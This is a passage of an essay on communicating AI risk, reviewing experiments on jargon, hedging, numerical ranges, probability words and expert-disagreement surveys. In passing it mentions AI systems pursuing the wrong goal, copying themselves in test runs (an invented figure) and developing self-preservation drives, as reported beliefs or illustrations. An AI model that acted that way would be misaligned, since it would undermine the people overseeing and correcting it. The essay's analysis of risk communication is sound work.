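Evidence on how wording affects trust in the author is also mixed. *From complexity to clarity* cites research in which people thought scientists were more intelligent when they wrote "job" instead of "occupation". Salzmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which texts seemed more credible when they had scientific features, such as references and details of methods. A writer could satisfy both groups of readers by describing the methods in everyday words.

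### Technical words in place of an explanation

The strongest recent evidence for plain words comes from experiments that varied the argument as well as the wording. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,698 participants rated explanations of, for example, why some sweets give off light when crushed. A *circular* explanation only restated that crushing the sweet can produce visible light. A *complete* one explained that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy that the material absorbs and gives off again as light.

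Cruz and Lombrozo then either added jargon, such as "charged leptons collide", or used it to replace plain text. The table shows how much the average ratings differed from those for the plain version.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon as replacement | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (no clear change) | −0.48 |
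| Complete | −0.08 (no clear change) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Cruz and Lombrozo found that adding jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but made complete explanations harder to understand and no more satisfying. People noticed the gaps in a circular explanation when it was written in plain words, but when it contained jargon, they assumed the jargon filled them. This happened even when the jargon was made up, such as "dryholysis", and when the explanations looked like social media posts. Circular explanations with jargon were still less satisfying than complete ones in plain words, with average ratings of about 3.5 and 4.4.

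Writers on AI risk can easily produce circular explanations. For example, "The model pursued the wrong goal because of an inner alignment failure" means only that the model pursued the wrong goal because it had the wrong goal. The technical term makes the sentence sound informative, but in plain words most readers would notice that the reason is missing. Plain words let readers see when a writer has left out a step, and may help the writer notice too, which is a better argument for PauseAI's advice than the danger of boring people.

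### What happens when people try to explain

People often believe that they understand a mechanism until they have to describe it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

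AI systems seem likely to produce the same illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is an expert at operating it but may know nothing about how it works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI system.

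Cruz and Lombrozo tested whether jargon makes an explanation less appealing once people have tried to explain the same thing themselves. In one experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations with and without jargon, wrote their own explanations of the same things, and then rated the originals again. They rated the versions with jargon about 1.1 points more satisfying the first time and about 0.5 points more satisfying the second time. Ratings of the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while ratings of the plain ones rose slightly. Asking people a follow-up question that the circular explanation couldn't answer reduced the gap similarly.

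When people were given an explanation with jargon and then wrote their own, only 22% of the explanations that Cruz and Lombrozo analysed contained any jargon. A reader of an AI explainer may likewise finish it satisfied with the term "inner alignment" but be unable to use it an hour later.

Warning people about overconfidence seems to work less well than having them test themselves. Salzmann and colleagues showed some of their students a four-and-a-half-minute video about the easiness effect, its causes and how to counteract it. Those students gave much the same ratings as the others. In earlier studies that Salzmann and colleagues review, telling readers that a subject was complex or controversial weakened parts of the effect but did not remove it.

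Trying to explain something shows people that they don't understand it, but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. It may also change their opinions. *Too humble for words* describes work by Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and colleagues, who hypothesised that people would hold less extreme political views once they discovered how little they understood the policies. A campaigner for a pause on AI might not want readers' views to become more moderate, even if those readers had learned something.

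A writer can still borrow the method by asking a question before answering it. After the sentence about misalignment, they might ask, "Why could a model pass every test and still have the wrong goal?" A reader who can only reply "because it is misaligned" has noticed that a step is missing and has a reason to read on. Asking "Do all misaligned models pass their tests?" would check whether the reader noticed the word "may". None of these experiments removed a qualification on its own, so they don't show how much a reader's answer would change if the writer had used "will" instead of "may".

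## Hedged claims and numerical ranges: experiments on uncertainty

Experiments on *hedging* test how people respond to expressions of uncertainty. Some participants read a claim qualified by a word such as "may", a stated limitation or a numerical range, while others read the same claim without the qualification. Most of these experiments measure whether participants trust the claim and its source, and fewer measure whether they understand how uncertain the claim is.

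### Four types of uncertainty

Experiments on hedging long seemed to contradict each other, partly because researchers were testing different things under the same name. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted the results by type of uncertainty. Their review covers 68 experiments on 38,947 people, reported in 48 publications.

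| Type | Where the uncertainty comes from | Example from science | Example about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | A known gap in knowledge | "much remains unknown and more research is still needed" | Researchers don't know whether the behaviour of today's models would develop into a loss of control |
| Technical | Limits of measurement or modelling, given as a number | A range of 7–15 cm, or a 65% chance | A model copied itself in 6% of test runs, with an error margin of 3–12% |
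| Consensus | Disagreement among experts or studies | Some scientists dispute a finding | Some experts consider loss of control implausible |
| Scientific | The possibility that later research will overturn what scientists now believe | The information is the best available, but it may change | Today's best theories of how AI learns may be wrong |

Gustafson and Rice call an effect positive if people became more inclined to believe the message, trust its source or follow its advice. A numerical range that made people believe a false claim would therefore count as having a positive effect. Their review excludes experiments that measured comprehension, so it doesn't show whether people understand hedged messages.

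Their results differ sharply by type. (Some publications tested several types or found effects in both directions.)

| Type | Publications that tested it | Positive overall effects | Negative overall effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Technical | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Consensus | 29 | 0 | 17 |
| Scientific | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The two zeros are the review's main finding, but its list of experiments contains an exception to each. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, giving a numerical range made people trust the source more but rate its expertise lower. In a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields, people who read about disagreement rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly. The pattern is still strong. Gustafson and Rice suggest this is because only consensus uncertainty gives readers direct evidence against a claim, by showing that somebody qualified rejects it.

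The effect of expressing uncertainty depends on the topic as well as the type of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice had tested all four types themselves in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (2019), an experiment on 2,247 Americans. Mentioning disagreement somewhat weakened a message about climate change but not messages about food labels or dangerous machinery. The other three types had no detectable effect on any of the messages.

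### What happens when researchers pool the results

Counting significant results gives an experiment on 100 people the same weight as one on 5,000, although the small one could easily miss a real effect. A *meta-analysis* avoids this by averaging effect sizes and giving more weight to the more precise studies. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 71 studies with 62,895 participants. They merged deficient and scientific uncertainty into one type, which they call epistemic.

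| Pooled effect (*d*) on | Epistemic | Technical | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the subject seems | +0.29 | +0.13 | +0.41 |
| Credibility | +0.09 | −0.06 (no clear effect) | −0.08 (no clear effect) |
| Attitudes and beliefs | −0.05 (no clear effect) | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Intention to act | −0.07 (no clear effect) | +0.04 (no clear effect) | −0.12 (no clear effect) |

These effects are small. With a *d* of −0.15, a randomly chosen reader of the unhedged text would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of the hedged one about 54% of the time, rather than 50%.

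Technical uncertainty appears to have worse effects here than in the earlier review, but the negative result for attitudes comes from only three studies. The two teams also define the term differently. Guo and colleagues count the statement that an estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower" as technical uncertainty, while Gustafson and Rice classify such statements as deficient uncertainty and reserve "technical" for numbers. Readers therefore need to know which definition a writer used to interpret a claim that technical uncertainty is harmless or harmful.

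The newest meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), covers only trust in the source. It found no overall effect across 28 studies, 23 of which had found none individually. Only seven of the studies had no major design faults. In some of the others, the text meant to be certain contained some uncertainty, or the hedged text differed in other ways too. Most also used invented communicators, whereas readers of AI warnings often know something about the speaker, such as which company pays them, and this could matter more than a hedge.

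### Numerical ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed comparison of uncertainty expressed in numbers and in words. In the first of its five experiments, 1,122 people read a short report on unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Everyone saw a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Another group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

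| Average answer (1–7) | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by a full point, while the range lowered it by 0.21 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Across the first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 standard deviations with the range and by 0.21 with the verbal statement.

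Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a precise range makes an admission of uncertainty look less like incompetence. But a range also gives readers more information. From the range, they can see that the unemployment figure is unlikely to be wrong by more than about 5%, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 1% or 30%, so lower trust may be a sensible response to the vaguer statement. The second experiment counts partly against this explanation, because readers paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. Doubling or halving the range, or changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

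The third experiment compared seven ways of hedging a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000. Writing "an estimated 116,000" had no effect compared with giving the number alone, even on how uncertain people found the figure. "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" made the number seem more uncertain without clearly lowering trust in it. "116,000 (±99,000)" gives the same range but lowered trust by about half a point, perhaps because some readers found the symbol off-putting. The difference between these two formats was much smaller in the fourth experiment, which used migration figures and a sample representative of the UK population by age, gender and region.

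For the fifth experiment, BBC News showed visitors to its website different versions of a real article on unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a survey, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the others did. These people had chosen to take part and already trusted official statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might react differently.

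A larger study supports the main result. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. The ranges may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers but did not affect trust in their source. But saying only that a number could be higher or lower made the source seem less trustworthy, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*.

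Ranges work less well in some medical settings. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites evidence that giving a range for a health risk can make the risk harder to understand, make it seem greater, and make the person providing it seem less credible. A range of probabilities, such as "between 10% and 30%", is harder for a patient to interpret than a range for the number of unemployed people. Estimates of extinction risk present the same difficulty.

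### What readers take "likely" to mean

Words for probability create a separate problem because two people can assign different numbers to the same word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tried to prevent this by defining such words numerically. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

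The definitions don't work well on their own. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the phrases in 24 countries and found that the public placed them closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People's interpretations came closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. A 2026 paper on medicines, *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, likewise recommends giving numbers with verbal probabilities because the numbers make interpretations more consistent.

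When readers interpret a probability phrase as closer to 50% than the writer meant, they underestimate likely risks and overestimate unlikely ones. Someone who reads "very likely" as 70% is less alarmed than the writer intended. But a writer who tries to reassure people by calling human extinction "very unlikely", meaning 1%, could frighten readers who take it to mean 20%.

Political views also affect how people read these words. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which how people interpreted the IPCC's phrases was strongly linked to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Numbers don't fully remove this problem. Van der Bles and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's views on climate change and gun laws influenced which part of a numerical range they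 considered most probable. If a writer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–20%, a worried reader may remember the 20% and a sceptic the 5%.

Some phrases have no fixed probability. For example, the International AI Safety Report says that some experts think loss of control is likely enough to deserve attention. How likely that is depends on how bad the outcome would be, and even a 1% chance of extinction might be enough.

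### Trust and prior belief

A hedge can also have opposite effects on two readers who interpret it the same way. Dries and colleagues asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each person then read a text saying that certain vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis. Half the texts also said that this evidence was uncertain and explained why. In a second experiment, 1,001 Americans read texts saying that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent in the United States since 1900.

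Mentioning uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the evidence fitted what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. In the hurricane experiment, people of all opinions trusted the hedged texts about equally, though hedging hardly changed the average level of trust.

Hedging did not always affect trust and belief in the same way. If a reader doubts that hurricanes have become more frequent, hedging a text that says they have would tend to make the reader trust it more but find it less persuasive. An AI safety campaigner who added a hedge might likewise gain a sceptic's trust without changing their mind.

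Applied to AI, these results suggest that Seth, the commenter who urged MIRI to mention disagreement, may be right about sceptics, while MIRI may be right that people already worried dislike a softened message. But in the vaccine experiment, the pattern was clear only for texts that reported no link with Bell's palsy. Van der Bles and colleagues did not find it for migration figures, perhaps because a plain official statistic challenged people's beliefs less directly.

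People also differ in how they feel about uncertainty. Dries and colleagues describe an experiment in which a news article that mentioned scientific uncertainty seemed more credible to people who like hearing about it and less credible to people who don't. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes another study, in which discussing uncertainty made a source seem more honest to 66% of participants. But admitting uncertainty can also make the same source seem less competent. If the two effects cancel out, a single question about "trust" may not detect either.

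### The quality of the evidence and who admits its limits

A range shows how far off a number might be, but not how good the evidence behind it is. A careful trial and a hasty one could both produce an estimate of 20–30%. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) tested statements about the quality of evidence in three experiments on public health information. People who were told that the evidence was weak, or that its quality was uncertain, trusted the information less and relied on it less when making decisions. Telling people that the evidence was strong made no difference compared with saying nothing about its quality.

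Readers seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. Writers therefore have an incentive not to say when evidence is weak, and their silence misleads readers. If an estimate rests on little evidence, a text that lowers readers' trust in the estimate informs them better than one that doesn't.

Trust may also depend on who discloses a study's limitations. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, describes two experiments led by Jakob Jensen on news stories about medical research. In the first, people trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists who had done the research disclosed its limitations. In the second, people trusted the medical profession more when unaffiliated researchers pointed out the limitations. The experiments measured trust in different groups, so they don't directly contradict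 each other, but writers can't draw a general rule from them. When OpenAI explains where its alignment tests fall short, readers might see honesty, or they might prefer to hear about the flaws from an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Whether early candour helps later

Most experiments end before anyone finds out whether the claim was right. A forecaster who makes a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong may lose more trust than they would have lost by hedging. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested this idea on 2,165 people in the United Kingdom on 22 December 2020, as COVID-19 vaccination was beginning there.

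Participants read a manufacturer's estimate of how effective or safe a hypothetical vaccine was. Some saw a single figure, some saw a range around it, and some saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. After answering other questions, they read an update based on several months of use. The new figure was at the pessimistic end of the original range. For example, the estimated rate of serious side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000.

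The range did not reduce people's initial willingness to be vaccinated. The only detectable drawback was that the range with an explanation lowered perceived safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the explanation mentioned side effects that might appear later. After bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen either version of the range were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen the single figure. The result after bad news about safety was similar but not quite significant. The range did almost nothing to stop the bad news from lowering people's opinions of how safe or effective the vaccine was.

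Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the manufacturer, but a 2022 trial led by Eleonora Batteux, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, measured trust in a government representative. Participants heard a government announcement about a vaccine and later learned that the vaccine was less effective than they had been told. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports that trust generally fell, but fell less among people who had first heard an uncertain announcement. That announcement combined a range with an explanation and other wording, so the trial cannot show which part helped.

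Both studies found some benefit from candour, but each presented the forecast and the bad news within an experiment. Real forecasts about AI take years to succeed or fail, and by then people may have forgotten the original hedge, or repeated reporting may have removed it.

The benefit of giving a range would be greater for some claims about AI than for others. Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI would reach AGI by the end of 2026. If he had said "between 2026 and 2032", a two-year delay would have been within his range. An extinction forecast can't be checked in this way. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to lose trust in the forecaster, and if it didn't, a forecast of 10% would not have been wrong. The public can compare a forecaster's range with the outcome only for intermediate developments, such as what AI systems can do by a given year.

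### A personal probability has no measured error margin

The reassuring results for numerical ranges come largely from quantities that somebody had measured or modelled. The UK's unemployment figure is an estimate from a sample. If statisticians drew many such samples and calculated a 95% range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true number. The invented test in which a model copied itself in 6 runs out of 100 has the same kind of error margin. With 10,000 runs and the same rate, the range would narrow from 3–12% to about 5.5–6.5%.

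Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He can't get this figure by counting how often past decades ended in extinction, so it is a *personal probability*, a statement of how strongly he expects something. One way to interpret a 10% probability is that 10 cents would be a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Some people's personal probabilities are more accurate than others'. If a forecaster gives 200 different events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen. But a good record on elections and product launches is limited evidence of skill at predicting an event with no precedent.

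The meaning of a range around a personal probability is also less clear. Suppose a researcher finds two arguments equally convincing, one implying a 5% chance of extinction and the other a 15% chance. Their overall probability is (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 15%) = 10%. The range "5–15%" shows how far the researcher's estimate would move if one argument proved correct, not that anyone has measured the chance to within five points. Someone who makes up a number, as Harford suspects some people do, could just as easily make up a range.

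Surveys can make the confusion worse because they produce real error margins. Imagine that 400 randomly chosen AI researchers estimate the risk of extinction from AI, and their answers average 15% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin for the average is 1.96 × 20 / √400, or about 2 points. A headline might report the risk as "15%, plus or minus 2". But the margin measures how precisely the survey estimated researchers' average opinion. If 40,000 researchers answered in the same way, it would shrink to 0.2 points without adding any knowledge about whether AI will cause extinction.

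"A 10% chance" is technical uncertainty by Gustafson and Rice's definitions, since it expresses uncertainty as a number. But most of the uncertainty behind it comes from gaps in knowledge and disagreement among experts, two types that had mixed or negative effects in their review. The finding that technical uncertainty rarely does harm therefore applies only partly to such estimates. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly caution that their own results concern present facts, and that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with.

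Some experiments in the review are closer to the case of AI. Residents of the San Francisco Bay Area trusted scientists more when an earthquake risk estimate came with an explanation of its limits. In a 2019 experiment on climate change, a numerical range increased trust and acceptance, but the benefit disappeared when the message also mentioned things that scientists could not predict. An honest account of extinction risk would nearly always need to mention such things. Forecasters of AI catastrophe also largely lack the records and physical models that earthquake and climate scientists have.

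### One extinction estimate written three ways

These results bear differently on three ways of writing the same researcher's opinion. The researcher and the range are invented.

| Wording | What readers learn | What they could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "AI may cause human extinction by 2036." | The writer doesn't rule it out | Almost any probability |
| "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2036." | The size of the estimate | Somebody measured or calculated the risk |
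| "One AI safety researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2036 at about 10%, and says that anything from 5% to 20% would be reasonable. This is a personal judgement, and other experts give much higher or lower figures." | The estimate, how firm it is, whose it is and what kind of number it is | The true chance must be between 5% and 20% |

The sentence with "may" is the easiest to defend and the least informative, because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 90% could both write it. Readers may not register the hedge, just as they didn't register "estimated" in the unemployment story.

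The bare 10% lets people compare the risk with others they know. But if readers assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, as the results on evidence quality suggest, they will probably give this figure more weight than its author would. Rounding Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%" also changes its meaning, because he gave only a minimum.

The longest version gives a central estimate with a range, the format that worked best for van der Bles and colleagues, and adds whose estimate it is and what it is based on. It could still lower trust in the number, particularly among people who already fear AI, and its final clause introduces expert disagreement, the type of uncertainty most often associated with negative effects. If a writer can add only one thing to the bare figure, it should probably be the source. "One researcher's guess is 10%" is shorter than the original sentence and makes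 clear that the figure is not a measurement.

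## Telling readers that experts disagree

A writer who adds that "other experts give much higher or lower figures" tells readers that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or why. Gustafson and Rice's review showed that mentioning disagreement can also weaken a message, so writers who mention it should at least describe it correctly. This is hard because surveys of AI researchers have asked very different questions.

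### What researchers answer when the question is a probability

The best-known figures date from late 2023, when 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues gave predictions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

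The median, or middle answer, was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist can therefore truthfully report either number as researchers' estimate of the risk. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, which hides that minority. The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power, so the 5% isn't an estimate of extinction alone.

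The answers varied widely. VentureBeat quotes the researchers' finding that one in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction. IFLScience quotes another finding, that 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave more than a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. The 51.4% figure probably includes people who answered exactly 10%, because no version of the question had a median answer above 10%.

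Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for two versions, one of which was limited to the next 100 years. The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. These results are logically inconsistent, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. People also favor round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

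Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The survey's organisers answer several critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 15% of the people they contacted took part. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

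This is good evidence that worried researchers were not overrepresented in the survey. It is a weaker response to Dietterich's complaint about the questions, because people who have barely thought about a subject may be the most likely to be influenced by how a question is worded.

### Other questions, other answers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. The most common answers were about malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk, though another 4% gave answers in a separate category for alignment and control.

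O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They also criticise the 2023 survey for requiring forecasts, which they think conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. But their results are compatible with the 2023 survey's. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open-ended question measures what comes to mind first, and a person can name only one thing.

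AI Impacts objects that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, while the survey team reports 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people invited, the higher figure counts everyone who started the survey, and the lower one counts only those whose answers the researchers analysed. Either way, the results leave out more than nine in ten of the people invited.

Two newer surveys covered different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more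 than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

| Source | What experts answered | Result | A summary that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | "Experts agree on a 5% risk" |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | What one thing worries you most? | 3% named existential risk | "Only 3% of researchers think AI could wipe us out" |
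| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | How likely is each of 24 risks to turn catastrophic by 2030? | Over 10% for 18 of them | "Experts see a 10% risk of extinction by 2030" |
| Sandle | Should frontier development slow or stop? | More than half in favour | "Most researchers expect a catastrophe" |

### Tools and agents

None of those results explains why experts differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind their risk estimates. The 111 participants had graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, and about two-thirds were academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters.

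People in the "controllable tool" cluster expect future AIs to have no goals or drives of their own. They think people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and they consider catastrophic risks overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

These clusters are tendencies, and many people held views from both. Field linked two beliefs even when their correlation was as low as 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. About 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, assuming that everyone answered both. That combination is reasonable,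 since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a campaigner could quote the 77% and a sceptic the 43%, both accurately and from the same survey.

Field also tested whether participants knew technical terms such as *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea behind Hinton's warning about shutdown, that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their final goals are. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. In the detailed results, however, 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew it a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

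Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with these ideas rather than disagreement. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Drexler and Mitchell both know the self-preservation argument well and dispute it.

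The survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed after any of them, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The comparison between professions appears to rest on even fewer people. Safety researchers rejected the off-switch statement much more firmly than academics (1.29 against 2.93 on a five-point scale), but all the published averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

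### A sentence that people can sign for different reasons

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for efforts to prevent human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", like efforts against pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The sentence is a real agreement about priorities, but it leaves open how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI would cause it and what anyone should do. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%. The company heads signed and went on building more powerful systems, while MIRI wants governments to shut that work down. A list of signatures also shows only that many eminent people accept a claim, and readers can't tell from it how many others would have refused to sign.

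Writers sometimes cite the statement in support of claims it doesn't make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it directly after asserting a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from *misaligned* AI is a significant threat. The statement doesn't mention misalignment, and a person who fears only that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could have signed it. The same passage adds that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means 62% gave a lower figure. Even a 5% chance could fairly be called a significant threat, but then the consensus is about the word "significant" and hides most of the disagreement.

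### Two quotations and a head count

Journalists often report a dispute by quoting one expert from each side. Critics call this *false balance* when most of the experts or most of the evidence is on one side. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke tested the effect of false balance on 327 people, using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned each participant to read a news article that argued for a link, one that argued against it, one that presented both sides, or an unrelated text. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

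An obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). All his participants saw how many experts on a panel took each position on several issues. The experts nearly all agreed on some issues and were split on others. One group also read comments from two experts who disagreed with each other.

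The count already showed how many experts were in each camp, so the comments added no information about that. Yet people who read the comments perceived less agreement in general and distinguished less clearly between the issues with strong agreement and those without. On the issues where experts nearly all agreed, they were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

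*Weight-of-evidence reporting* still quotes both sides, but tells readers where most of the experts or evidence lie. Kohl and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions...*, found that it could remove some of the extra uncertainty that conflicting claims create. This partial effect fits Koehler's result that telling readers how many experts hold each view helps, but vivid comments from two opposing experts still make opinion seem more evenly split than it is.

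Unlike vaccines, AI risk has no near-unanimous majority of experts for the quotations to hide, but they still distort the picture. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of doom, from less than 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey were certain of neither survival nor doom, but an article that quotes those two would suggest that experts are certain of one or the other. The people on the list also don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

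Weight-of-evidence reporting is also harder to apply to a forecast. A count of expert views on vaccines is a proxy for a large body of studies that most of those experts have reason to trust, whereas a count of views on extinction mostly records personal probabilities. A writer can report how expert opinion on extinction is divided but should not present that as the weight of the evidence.

### How people explain a quarrel between experts

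Readers who learn that experts disagree will usually want to know why, and they may supply their own reason if the writer doesn't give one. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked members of the US public about disputes over 56 forecasts from seven fields. Three explanations stood out: that the experts are incompetent, that money or ideology biases them, and that the subject is too complex and random for anyone to predict.

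People who had little education or said they knew little about the topic were the most likely to blame incompetence. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable tended to suspect bias. The most educated and cognitively able were the most likely to say that the question was hard. These are differences between groups in a survey, so they don't show that more education would change anyone's explanation.

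Someone reading about AI could put experts' disagreement down to incompetence, money or uncertainty about how future systems will behave. Hubinger works for a company that sells AI, so a suspicious reader could dismiss his warning as marketing, or find it more credible because it goes against his employer's interest. A sceptic at another company could be protecting its products. Such suspicion is sometimes justified, and a writer should say who employs each expert. But well-informed academics with no financial stake also disagree, and uncertainty about future systems explains why.

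### Messages about agreement

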